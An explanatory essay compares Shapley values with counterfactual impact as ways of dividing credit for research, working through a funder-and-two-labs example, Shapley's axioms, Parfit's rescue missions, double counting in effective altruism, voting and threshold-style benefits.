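# Shapley values and counterfactual impact: two ways to divide credit for research

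## What the two measures are and how each is calculated

Counterfactual impact and the Shapley value are two ways of measuring how much credit each contributor should get for something they produced together. A contributor's counterfactual impact is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without them, allowing for how everyone else would have responded. This is a formal version of the everyday idea of the difference somebody made. A contributor's Shapley value is the average value they add when they join, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve and how their members might divide the proceeds, and is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953.

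The two measures can easily give different answers in research. Suppose that a result needs one funder's money and either of two labs could produce it. Lab A has the stronger team and produces a result worth 100, in whatever unit one uses for the value of research. With the same money, lab B would have produced a weaker version worth 60. Lab B's version adds nothing once lab A's exists, and neither lab can do the work unfunded. The funder can fairly say that there would have been no result without its grant. Lab A did the work that people now use, but without lab A, the grant would still have produced a result worth 60 through lab B. Lab B therefore has a weaker claim to credit than lab A, but it may still have some.

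Both measures are calculated from the same set of numbers, called coalition values. The contributors are the players, and a player can be a person, an organisation or a system. $N$ is the set of all players, here $\{F, A, B\}$ for the funder and the two labs. A coalition $S$ is any subset of $N$, and its coalition value $v(S)$ is the value of what its members would produce without the other players. Three players form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. In the example, $v(\{F,A\}) = 100$, $v(\{F,B\}) = 60$ and $v(\{F,A,B\}) = 100$, and the other five coalitions have a value of zero.

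Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, treats $v(S)$ as the amount that coalition $S$ can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. Covarrubias, in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Shapley values*, treats it as the total expected value of the coalition's members working together. This second definition suits research better because players outside a coalition are rarely trying to stop it. The calculation also depends on judgements about who belongs in $N$ and what each coalition would have produced.

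### Counterfactual impact

In these symbols the counterfactual impact of player $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

where $N \setminus \{i\}$ means everyone except $i$. Sempere, in *Shapley values*, a 2019 essay that recommends the Shapley value over counterfactual impact, writes the same thing as the value of the world minus the value of the world without the agent.

Without the funder there is no result, so the funder's counterfactual impact is 100 − 0 = 100. Without lab A, the funder turns to lab B and the result is worth 60, so lab A's impact is 100 − 60 = 40. Without lab B, nothing changes, so lab B's impact is 100 − 100 = 0. The three figures add up to 140, although the result is worth 100.

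All three figures are correct, but adding them is a mistake. Each compares the actual world with a different imagined one, so the figures need not sum to the value produced. If the funder claims 100 in its annual report and lab A claims 40 in its own, the total of 140 is more than the value produced. Adding up claims to the same result so that the sum exceeds that value is called double counting.

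The subtraction also depends on a guess about what other people would have done. Lab A's figure of 40 holds only if the funder would have gone to lab B. If the funder would have left the money in the bank, there would have been no result without lab A, and lab A's counterfactual impact is 100. So here $v(N \setminus \{i\})$ has to be the value the remaining players would have produced, which may be less than the most they could have produced.

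### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages many comparisons instead of making just one. If the players join a group one at a time, each can be credited with the amount they add to its value. That amount depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. Three players can join in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders.

| Joining order | Funder adds | Lab A adds | Lab B adds |
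|---|---|---|---|
| F, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| F, B, A | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| A, F, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, F | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, F, A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| B, A, F | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 360 | 180 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 60 | 30 | 10 |

In the second row, for instance, the funder arrives first and adds nothing without a lab. Lab B then brings the value to 60, and lab A raises it to 100. Every row adds up to 100 because the value goes from zero to the full $v(N)$ in any order of arrival, so the averages also add up to 100.

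Writing out every order soon becomes hopeless, so the general formula groups together all the orders in which the same players come before $i$:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $\phi_i(v)$ is the Shapley value of player $i$, $n$ is the number of players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds to the coalition $S$, which economists call a marginal contribution. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $n!$ orders in total. Only two terms are nonzero for lab A. It adds 100 when only the funder has arrived before it, which has probability 1/6, and 40 when both the funder and lab B have, which has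 probability 1/3. Its Shapley value is therefore 16.7 + 13.3 = 30, as in the table.

*1-convex extensions of incomplete cooperative games and the average value* (2021) gives this formula alongside an equivalent one that is easier to put into words. For each coalition size, from zero other players to all $n-1$ of them, the second formula averages what the player adds, and then it averages those results. Counterfactual impact is what the player adds to the coalition of everybody else, so it is one of the terms in the Shapley value, with a weight of $1/n$. For lab A it is the 40 that entered the sum above with a weight of one third. With a single player the two measures are equal, and Sempere suggests thinking of the Shapley value as an extension of counterfactual reasoning.

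The Shapley value requires much more information than counterfactual impact. Calculating counterfactual impact for all $n$ players takes $n+1$ coalition values, one for the full group and one for the group without each player. The Shapley value needs a value for every possible coalition. With ten players, that means 1,023 estimates instead of 11. Sempere acknowledges that exact calculation becomes intractable for large groups, though a random sample of coalitions can give an approximation.

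Lab B's share of 10 comes entirely from the second row of the table, where it joins the funder before lab A does, even though the world gets the same result with or without lab B. Lab B probably couldn't get this share by bargaining. Serrano's survey *Cooperative Games* (2007) compares the Shapley value with the core, which is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving and working alone. In this example, every division in the core gives lab B nothing, because the funder and lab A can produce the full 100 by themselves and would reject any deal that gave them less. Serrano treats the core as a good prediction of what unrestricted bargaining would lead to, and the Shapley value as a good answer to what the players ought to receive, so lab B's 10 is a judgement about fairness.

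### The four axioms

Shapley justified averaging over joining orders, with equal weight on each, by writing down properties that a fair division ought to have and proving that this rule is the only one that has them all. In the list below, a game is a set of players together with their coalition values, and $\phi_i(v)$ is now the share that any proposed rule, not necessarily Shapley's, gives to player $i$ in the game $v$.

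1. Efficiency: the shares add up exactly to the total value. $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$.
2. Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
3. Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
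4. Additivity: if the same players produce two separate things, a player's share of the two together is the sum of the player's shares of each. $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

"Efficiency" here means that the shares add up to exactly the total being divided. The name is misleading, because the property has nothing to do with value for money.

Shapley proved in 1953 that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Serrano finds this surprising because the formula is an average of what a player adds to different groups, yet none of the axioms refers to these additions, except perhaps the one about null players.

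In the simplest kind of game, some group $T$ produces a fixed value if all its members take part and nothing otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null players and get zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to the fixed value. The axioms therefore allow only one division in such a game. Every other game is a sum of these simple games, some of them possibly with a minus sign, so additivity determines the shares there too.

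The game of the funder and the two labs breaks up into 100 that the funder and lab A produce as a pair, plus 60 that the funder and lab B produce as a pair, minus 60 for all three together. The last piece corrects for overlap, since the three of them produce 100 and not 160. Split each piece equally among its members:

- The funder gets 50 + 30 − 20 = 60.
- Lab A gets 50 − 20 = 30.
- Lab B gets 30 − 20 = 10.

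These are the figures that came out of the six joining orders.

Shapley's original list of axioms was shorter than the modern one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry has three, and its efficiency axiom also covers null players: if all the value in a game comes from the members of a group $T$, then their shares add up to $v(T)$. Applying this to $T$, and then to $T$ with one null player added, shows that the null player's share must be zero. Sempere writes that the null player property can be derived from the other three axioms, which is true with Shapley's efficiency axiom but false with plain efficiency, the version Sempere uses. For example, splitting the total equally among all players satisfies plain efficiency, symmetry and additivity, but gives a null player as much as anyone else.

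Of the four axioms, additivity has the weakest claim to be a principle of fairness. Serrano describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. In *It Pays to Brag?*, which applies the axioms to scientific results, software and legal documents, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) also consider it harder to defend than efficiency or the null player axiom. The Shapley value can be derived without additivity, however. Serrano reports a 1985 theorem by the economist H. P. Young that drops both additivity and the null player axiom. Young instead required that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games receive the same share in both. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry.

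Counterfactual impact satisfies three of the four axioms. A player who adds nothing to any coalition has an impact of zero, interchangeable players have equal impacts, and impacts on two separate projects add up. It fails efficiency, as the total of 140 showed. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that any rule that takes a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions satisfies additivity and the null player axiom, but in general neither efficiency nor symmetry. Counterfactual impact is one such rule, with all the weight on the coalition of everybody else. It keeps symmetry because it weights every player's contributions in the same way. The two measures therefore differ only on efficiency, and choosing counterfactual impact means giving up the requirement that the credits sum to the total.

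### Where the measures agree and where they part

The two measures differ most when every contributor is necessary or when any one of them would have been enough. If $n$ contributors together produce something worth $V$ and all are necessary, removing any one reduces the value to zero. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of $V$, and the impacts sum to $nV$. In any joining order, only the last contributor to arrive adds value. Each contributor is last in one out of every $n$ orders, so each has a Shapley value of $V/n$. In Sempere's example, two donors, Alice and Bob, each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 and a Shapley value of 7.5.

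Suppose instead that any one of the $n$ contributors ($n \geq 2$) could have produced $V$ alone. If one is removed, the others still produce $V$, so everyone's counterfactual impact is zero. Only the first contributor to arrive adds anything, and each Shapley value is again $V/n$. Sempere's example is the invention of calculus. If Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have invented it, and vice versa. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero and a Shapley value of half the total.

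Dividing counterfactual impact by the number of contributors gives a sensible split for Alice and Bob, but not for Newton and Leibniz, who each have a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value gives each contributor $V/n$ in both situations, so the shares alone don't show whether removing one contributor would have eliminated all of the value or none of it.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. If a contributor adds more when joining a larger group, its counterfactual impact is at least as large as its Shapley value, because counterfactual impact measures what it adds when it joins last. If it adds less when joining a larger group, its counterfactual impact is at most as large. Research tends to mix the two patterns. A funder and a lab make each other's contributions more valuable, while two labs that could do the same work make each other's less valuable. Both effects apply to lab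 A, whose counterfactual impact of 40 is above its Shapley value of 30. For lab B, the overlap with lab A has the larger effect, so its counterfactual impact is 0 and its Shapley value is 10.

If lab B in the example were as good as lab A, so that $v(\{F,B\})$ was 100, both labs would have a counterfactual impact of zero and the funder's would still be 100. The Shapley values would be 66.7 for the funder and 16.7 for each lab. Shapley solved the same game in 1967 as a market in gloves, where one trader has a left glove, two traders have a right glove each, and a matching pair sells for a dollar. The holder of the left glove gets $0.667 and each of the others $0.167. With eight right gloves, the holder of the left glove gets $0.889. Likewise, a funder with eight equally good labs to choose from would get almost nine tenths of the Shapley credit.

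Contributors can all have zero counterfactual impact and still have different Shapley values. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a bill. One party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each. If any single party stays away, the rest can still pass the bill, so every party has a counterfactual impact of zero. The large party's Shapley value is 1/3, because it turns a losing group into a winning one when it arrives third or fourth, which happens in a third of the possible orders. The five small parties divide the remaining 2/3 equally, so each has a Shapley value of 2/15.

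The two measures agree when contributions add up. Suppose each player $i$ produces a fixed amount $a_i$ whoever else takes part, so that $v(S)$ is the sum of the amounts for the members of $S$. Player $i$ then adds $a_i$ in every joining order, so the Shapley value is $a_i$. Removing player $i$ lowers the total by $a_i$, so the counterfactual impact is also $a_i$. For example, if two labs work on unrelated problems with their own money and produce results worth 30 and 50, they get credits of 30 and 50 under both measures, which sum to the total of 80. The measures can disagree only when one contributor's work changes the value of another's, as the funder's grant does for both labs and lab A's success does for lab B.

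## The case for counting the difference each contributor makes

Defenders of counterfactual impact mostly have choices in mind. Someone deciding whether to fund a lab or join a project is choosing between a future in which they do and one in which they don't. On this view, they should pick the better future, and the number of other people who help bring it about doesn't affect how good it is. The funder in the earlier example should therefore use its counterfactual impact of 100 when deciding whether to make the grant, because Lab A's claim to 40 doesn't make the grant matter any less.

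### Parfit's rescue missions

The classic argument for this view comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who criticised its rival in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the rival view, which he called the share-of-the-total view, each person who helps to produce a benefit has done an equal share of the good. Parfit tested this view on two imaginary rescues.

In the First Rescue Mission, floodwater threatens a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Five people, including you, are available. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handed, and the other four would still save the miners. If all five of you stand on the platform, each has a share of 20 lives. Since 20 is more than 10, the share-of-the-total view implies that you should join, but then the ten people die when everyone could have been saved.

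In the Second Rescue Mission there is no fifth person, so the 100 people die unless you and the other three all take part. You could instead save 50 others by yourself. Your share of the joint rescue would be 25 lives, so the view implies that you should leave. If you do, 50 more people die than if you had stayed.

| | First mission | Second mission |
|---|---|---|
| Total saved if you join | 100 | 100 |
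| Total saved if you go elsewhere | 110 | 50 |
| Your equal share if you join | 20 | 25 |
| Number you save alone elsewhere | 10 | 50 |
| Choice by equal shares | Join | Go elsewhere |
| Choice that saves most lives | Go elsewhere | Join |

Parfit then tries to repair the view by counting how you change the others' shares. In the first mission, the other four would have had 25 lives each without you, and your arrival cuts each share to 20. Subtracting their total loss of 4 × 5 = 20 lives from your own share of 20 leaves zero, so you rightly go to save the ten. In the second mission, your arrival raises the other three from nothing to 25 each. Adding those 75 lives to your own 25 gives 100, which rightly beats 50. But each of the four rescuers is now credited with all 100 lives, so the repaired figures are counterfactual impacts rather than shares. Parfit concludes that the whole procedure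 amounts to a simpler rule, which is to act in the way that saves the most lives.

The repair gives the same result for any rule whose shares add up to the total. Let $s_j$ be player $j$'s share when everyone takes part, and $s'_j$ the share $j$ would get if player $i$ were absent. Then

$$s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (s_j - s'_j) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

because the first set of shares adds up to $v(N)$ and the second to $v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Shapley values behave in the same way. Lab A's Shapley value was 30. Without lab A, the funder and lab B would have split 60 equally, so lab A's presence raises the funder's share from 30 to 60 and lowers lab B's from 30 to 10. The sum is 30 + 30 − 20 = 40, which is lab A's counterfactual impact. Anyone who starts from a fair share and then takes account of what they do to everyone else's share ends up here. Parfit's target is therefore the use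 of a bare share to make a choice. The argument gives no reason against dividing up credit afterwards for some other purpose.

Parfit accepts that his rule has a counterintuitive consequence. Suppose you could save either J's life or K's arm, and you know that someone else will certainly save J if you don't. You should save K's arm. Saving J's life would benefit J enormously in the ordinary sense of the word, but not at all in Parfit's revised sense. A lab that solves a major problem a week before its rival is in much the same position as someone who saves J.

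### Claims that add up to too much

Adding these figures together causes problems. In *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), Joey Savoie complained that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, were all claiming the same achievements. He compared them to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups used their own methods to estimate the deaths from different diseases. A staff member added up the estimates for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one poor country and found that they exceeded the country's total deaths.

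Savoie's main example is a donor who gives $1,000. The donor hears about effective altruism from Charity Science, where Savoie worked, reads blog posts by Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, signs both pledges, and then gives the money to GiveWell, which recommends charities. All four organisations count the donation. If each spent $500 to win it, each can report a return of two to one, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Savoie saw the same pattern in Fortify Health, a new charity. Its founders, Charity Science and the early donors could each say that it would not have existed without them.

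Defenders of counterfactual impact reply that these claims, like those of the funder and lab A, are all correct but cannot be added. Suppose that Victoria hears of effective altruism only through Giving What We Can, and then gives $1 million to charities that she finds only through Animal Charity Evaluators. Victoria and the two organisations were all necessary, so each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. The sum of $3 million is meaningless, because it would need a single imagined world in which Victoria did nothing and also did whatever she would have done without Giving What We Can. The same puzzle can arise when one person acts alone. If you pull a drowning child out of a pond, call an ambulance and give CPR until it comes, you have saved one child, even though all three actions may have been necessary.

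This argument is logically correct, but it does not resolve Savoie's practical worry. The defenders agree that the movement in his example would have done better to give the $2,000 directly to good charities. They treat this as a failure of coordination, separate from the question of what each organisation can truthfully say about itself.

They also warn that people often forget that others would have acted differently, as the funder would have done by turning to lab B. Suppose that the Against Malaria Foundation puts $1 million into distributing bed nets, and that the British government would otherwise have put in $500,000. The foundation's impact is then $1 million of nets, minus the $500,000 of nets that the government would have funded, plus whatever good the government did with its money instead. This is called funging, where one funder's money displaces another's. Leverage is where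 one funder's money attracts another's. If the foundation's commitment had attracted $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, the good done by that money would count towards the foundation's impact, minus the good the money would have done elsewhere.

The same warning answers an objection to Parfit. Suppose that in the Second Rescue Mission each of the four rescuers could instead save fifty people alone. Each seems to save 100 lives by joining and only 50 by leaving, yet they would save 200 if they all left. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post defending the counterfactual view, considers what the others would do. If one rescuer's leaving would lead the other three to give up the joint mission and each save fifty people alone, leaving saves 200 and is the right choice. Joining is better only if the other three would stay on the platform regardless, because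 then leaving saves 50 people and loses 100.

That still allows four stubborn rescuers to save 100 people when they could have saved 200, because each correctly judges that leaving on their own would be worse. Parfit answered in 1984 that people who have done the best they can, given what others do, should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better and whether they could persuade it to. Persuading the group is also an act, and in this case it would save another 100 lives.

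A donor's best choice therefore depends heavily on which decisions other people have already made. Suppose GiveWell spends $6 on research, The Life You Can Save spends $6 on promoting it, and together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. If the research will happen anyway, a donor who pays for the promotion raises $10 with $6. But if GiveWell would do the research only because someone is going to promote it, the donor's $6 leads to $12 of spending to raise $10, which is a loss if GiveWell's $6 would otherwise have gone to equally good charities. A donor large enough to pay for both should compare the $10 with the $12.

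*The value of coordination* (2016), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly distinguishes simple "single player" counterfactual analysis from a "multiplayer" version. Under the simple version, donors should hold back until nobody else will fund a charity. The multiplayer version implies that they should give their fair share to every charity they think worth funding, or find a new one good enough for the community to fund. 80,000 Hours has also said that it rarely claims more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It usually assumes that the person would otherwise have made the same move six months to four years later. Estimates this modest seldom add up to more than the total impact, although outsiders cannot easily check them.

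### Small chances and votes

Counterfactual impact gives its strangest results when nobody's contribution was necessary. By this measure, Newton and Leibniz each had zero impact on the invention of calculus, since the other also invented it. In one of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him any worse off, given what the other did. In Parfit's Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on a platform to save a hundred lives when four would have been enough. Together they save the hundred, but none of them individually makes a difference.

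In 1984 Parfit addressed these cases by considering sets of acts. The two shooters act wrongly because they together kill the man, and the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently. This does not settle the Third Rescue Mission, where the miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, so there are ten equally small groups. It also fits poorly with the First Rescue Mission. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston objected that this solution commits Parfit to thinking that merely taking part can matter, which he had denied when he rejected the share-of-the-total view. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that the smallest-group test relies on the wrong comparison, and that the groups it picks out make nobody worse off in the cases it was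 meant to solve.

By then Parfit had given it up himself. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he says that the mistake was his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He argues that when I ask what I should do, what you do is part of my circumstances. Since I rarely know those circumstances for certain, I should go by expected results, weighting each possible result by its probability. He imagines miners who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first floodgate saves ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The third gate is the right choice because it saves nine expected lives, against five for each of the others, even though one of those would have saved ten.

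Counterfactual impact seems much less odd for choices made in advance if we calculate it from expected results. A rescuer who doesn't know how many others will come has some chance of being the fourth on the platform, so going has a positive expected impact even if five people turn up. But once everyone knows that five people came, or that both Newton and Leibniz developed calculus, the counterfactual impact of each person is zero, and a prize committee that relied on it would have nobody to reward.

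Voting is the standard example of a tiny chance of a large effect. Parfit reports estimates that a voter in a large marginal state had about one chance in a hundred million of deciding an American presidential election. The country then had two hundred million people, so if the better candidate's victory was worth $b$ to the average American, a vote had an expected value of $2b$. Voting was worthwhile as long as $b$ was more than half the burden of voting. He counts ignoring such small chances as another mistake in moral mathematics.

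Opponents of credit-sharing have also used voting as an example against it. Suppose that ten million people elect a politician who will do $10 billion more good than the rival, and that each voter had a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. An equal share of the benefit is $1,000 per voter. If a vote is worth that share multiplied by the chance of being decisive, it is worth a tenth of a cent, and voting is not worth an altruist's time. If it is worth the full $10 billion multiplied by that chance, it is worth $10,000, which easily justifies spending five minutes to vote.

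The reply is that this discounts the same benefit twice, once by share and once by probability. A Shapley value already includes in its average the joining orders in which a vote changes nothing, so it shouldn't also be multiplied by the chance of being decisive. A voter who used shares properly would compare $1,000 with the five minutes it takes to vote, and would go to vote. This reply rules out the tenth of a cent, but it doesn't show that $1,000 is right. The share depends on how many people voted for the winner, while the chance of being decisive depends on how close the election is. The share equals the expected effect of a vote only if that chance is one in ten million. If the politician was certain to win by a landslide, each supporter's share of the victory is still $1,000, but the expected effect of one more vote is close to zero.

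Suppose a project worth $1 billion will fail unless you take one last step that costs you $2, and your share of the credit would be a billionth. If you counted only that share, you would value the step at $1 and decline, and the world would lose $1 billion. Some defenders of sharing credit reply that the calculation should also include what everyone else gave up. If a billion people each had to put in $2, the project cost $2 billion and should never have started. But by the time the last person has to decide, the others have already spent their money, and the only choice left is whether to spend $2 to gain $1 billion.

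### Who saved the boy's life?

The argument reached a wider public in March 2024, when *Wired* published *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, an attack on the movement by the philosopher Leif Wenar (2024). Wenar criticized the claim by William MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, that a donor can save a life for a few thousand dollars. He asked readers to imagine a young boy in Malawi saved from malaria by a bed net, and doubted that the donor deserved all the credit. Other people had developed the nets, and the boy's mother had decided to trust the aid workers and use the net they gave her.

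Defenders of the donors thought this repeated the first mistake Parfit identified. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism* uses a panel of nine judges to argue that two things can both cause the same outcome. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* uses a panel of three. If two of them vote for a debater, the debater and both of those judges are each counterfactually responsible for the win.

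The same post gives two arguments against dividing credit by the number of people involved. In the first, you can either get someone to tell his friend to pull three children out of ponds, or buy a rope from a vending machine and pull out two children yourself. Three people share the credit for the first rescue, so you get credit for one life instead of the two you would get for the second, even though the first rescue saves one more child. In the second argument, you can pay $100 for either a person or a robot to deliver a life-saving medicine. If only people share credit, the robot is twice as good a purchase, and it is hard to see why it should be. The robot is a problem for Shapley values too, because they depend on which contributors count as players.

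These arguments don't answer Wenar's question, which was about what the donor deserves. A reader replied to the 2026 post that Wenar was talking about assigning credit, where the aim is to divide a fixed amount fairly, while Parfit's rule is for making decisions. That seems the best reading of the passage. Someone who took part in the Second Rescue Mission and then publicly claimed to have saved a hundred people, without mentioning the other three rescuers, would have made a true counterfactual claim but behaved badly. But Wenar's passage gives donors no reason to send their money elsewhere. The mother's decision to use the net does not make the boy's survival worth any less, and if he would have died without the donation, a donor choosing between charities should count the full value of his life.

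### Benefits that come in lumps

This assumes that the person choosing can estimate what their contribution would change. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators often can't. Evaluators typically divide a programme's past benefits by its past costs, or the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs, and expect the next dollar to do about as well, which Côté and Steuwer call "myopic marginalism". This works for bed nets because one more net does about as much good as the one before.

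Using past contributions to predict the next one fails when benefits come in lumps. Suppose a farmer has a rock that takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing, so a farmer who judged the next worker by the last would never hire another. Counterfactual impact itself handles this case well, because both workers are necessary and so each has an impact of one rock.

Their harder examples are social customs that people follow because everyone else does. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. A campaigner who persuades families one at a time will seem to achieve nothing, or even to harm the first families, until one more family is enough to make the rest follow. Nobody knows in advance how many families that will take. Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value gives the right answer here in principle,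 but that calculating it requires knowing what every possible group would achieve, which nobody knows either. They conclude that evaluators cannot reliably rank lumpy programmes against smooth ones, and that donors may reasonably choose either.

Côté and Steuwer write about aid and development, but some research is lumpy in the same way. Half a proof may be worth nothing, and so may an experiment that runs out of money before it has enough data. Many of these cases resemble Côté and Steuwer's example of a water treatment plant, which does nothing until someone has paid its known fixed costs and then produces clean water at a steady rate. They regard that case as manageable. A funder who knows the minimum cost of an experiment can treat paying it as a single decision. A funder with a hundred past grants, most of which led nowhere, can also learn something from their average result if the next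 application resembles the earlier ones. If the funder has already paid for the best ideas, the average will overstate what the next grant is likely to achieve.

Judging contributors by the difference they make is hardest when a result matters only if enough other people take it up. Suppose that a hundred AI developers could adopt a new safety test, and that the benefit, worth 600, arrives all at once when the number of adopters reaches an unknown threshold. Forty have adopted it so far and nothing has happened. Judged by past returns, recruiting another developer is worth zero. But if the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 41 to 100, the next developer has a one in sixty chance of reaching it, so the expected benefit is 10. This is Parfit's reasoning about small chances, and it shows that a choice can be judged by its expected difference even when the benefit arrives all at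 once. The equal odds are a guess, however, and Côté and Steuwer would say that knowing only the range is too little information to judge by. A funder who thought the threshold was probably near 45 would value the next developer several times more highly.

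## The case for dividing the total by Shapley shares

The case for Shapley values begins when several people each judge the same project by what their own contribution will change. A single donor who correctly estimates what a gift will change has little need for another measure. Sempere made this case to effective altruists in 2019. He proposed using Shapley values to choose between projects as well as to share out credit, with each person picking the project where their own Shapley value was largest. He said he was pretty confident, though he described his enthusiasm as "on the verge of partisanship".

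### Totals that are too large, or zero

Alice and Bob's counterfactual impacts summed to 30, though their project was worth 15, and Newton's and Leibniz's summed to zero. The post *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* treats such paradoxes as only apparent, but Sempere expects a measure of impact to add up to what people achieved together.

Sempere thinks GiveWell faced a case like the invention of calculus when it assessed the Iodine Global Network, which works on adding iodine to salt. GiveWell listed the network as a standout charity but did not fully recommend it, and he attributes this to similar considerations. If another organisation would have taken the network's place, the network's counterfactual impact was zero and its Shapley value was half the benefit of iodised salt. A donor deciding whether to fund the network should use counterfactual impact, because in that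 case the money would change nothing. But a historian of salt iodisation who used it would have nobody to credit, like the prize committee for calculus.

Harm can go uncounted in the same way. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, and put their copy online. The first release does all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. If any one of the ten had held back, the others would still have caused that damage, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Each has a Shapley value of −1 million.

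A counterfactual impact of zero is a poor measure of responsibility, but it is less clearly bad as advice. Someone who knows that nine others will publish cannot prevent the damage by refusing, but people are rarely that certain, as with Parfit's rescuers. If each of the other nine has an even chance of publishing, there is one chance in 512 that none of them will, so publishing does an expected 19,500 units of harm. If each has only a one in ten chance, the expected harm is about 3.9 million. Counterfactual reasoning therefore gives a strong reason to refrain when few others are likely to publish and almost none when many are. The Shapley value has a different weakness, because each person's share of the blame shrinks as more people take part. A publisher who recruited ninety others would cut their own share from 1 million to 100,000.

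Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, discusses a similar case from moral philosophy. George is a newly qualified chemist with a young family, and his only job offer is to develop chemical weapons. If he refuses, an equally capable chemist will take the job. Woodard thinks George has a reason to refuse anyway, because the best thing the chemists could do together is all refuse, and refusing is his part in that. Woodard holds that this reason exists even if the other chemists won't do their part, though George also has to weigh it against the good the job would do his family. This reason seems to capture what is wrong with the tenth release better than either number does.

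### Two donors and three projects

Sempere gives Alice and Bob a choice. They can each put $1,000 into the joint project, for a total value of 15, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10, for a total of 20. Each person's counterfactual impact is 15 if both join and 10 if both work separately, so Sempere concludes that people who maximise their counterfactual impact will both join and produce 15 instead of 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 if both join and 10 if both work separately, so people who maximise their Shapley value will fund the separate projects.

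The conclusion about counterfactual impact doesn't follow. Alice controls only her own $1,000, so she cannot choose between a world where both join and a world where neither does. Her choice depends on Bob, as the total value in each case shows:

| | Bob funds the joint project | Bob funds his own |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds her own | 10 | 20 |

The table assumes that the joint project achieves nothing if only one donor funds it, as Sempere's figure of 15 for each donor requires. If Bob funds the joint project, Alice should join him, because 15 is more than 10. If he funds his own, she should fund hers, because 20 is more than 10. The same holds for Bob. Counterfactual reasoning can therefore lead to either outcome, worth 15 or 20, and doesn't push anyone into the worse one. If Alice doesn't know what Bob will do, she should join only if she thinks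 there is more than a two-thirds chance that he will, so at even odds she should fund her own project.

Sempere makes the same point with an example of twenty people who can either work together on a project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. He writes that if they all maximised counterfactual impact, they would choose the joint project and produce 100 instead of 200. But joining is best only for someone who expects all nineteen others to join. If each of the others joins independently with probability $p$, the expected value of joining is $100p^{19}$, which is more than 10 only when $p$ is above about 0.89.

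Alice's impact of 15 rests on an assumption about what Bob would have done without her, as it did for the rescuers who could each have saved fifty people alone. If he would have funded his own project, the world without Alice has a value of 10. Her impact is then 15 − 10 = 5 when they join and 20 − 10 = 10 when they work separately, so her counterfactual impact is larger in the better outcome. *Counterfactual credit assignment* describes a similar case in which two people can each press one of two buttons once. Every press of the green button spares two chickens from life on a factory farm, and the red button spares three chickens if both people press it. If Alice is almost sure that Bob will press red whatever she does, her impact is 3 if she presses red and 2 if she presses green. If she expects him to copy her, pressing red saves three chickens but loses the two that Bob would have saved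 with green. Her impact is then only 1 with red and still 2 with green, so she should press green.

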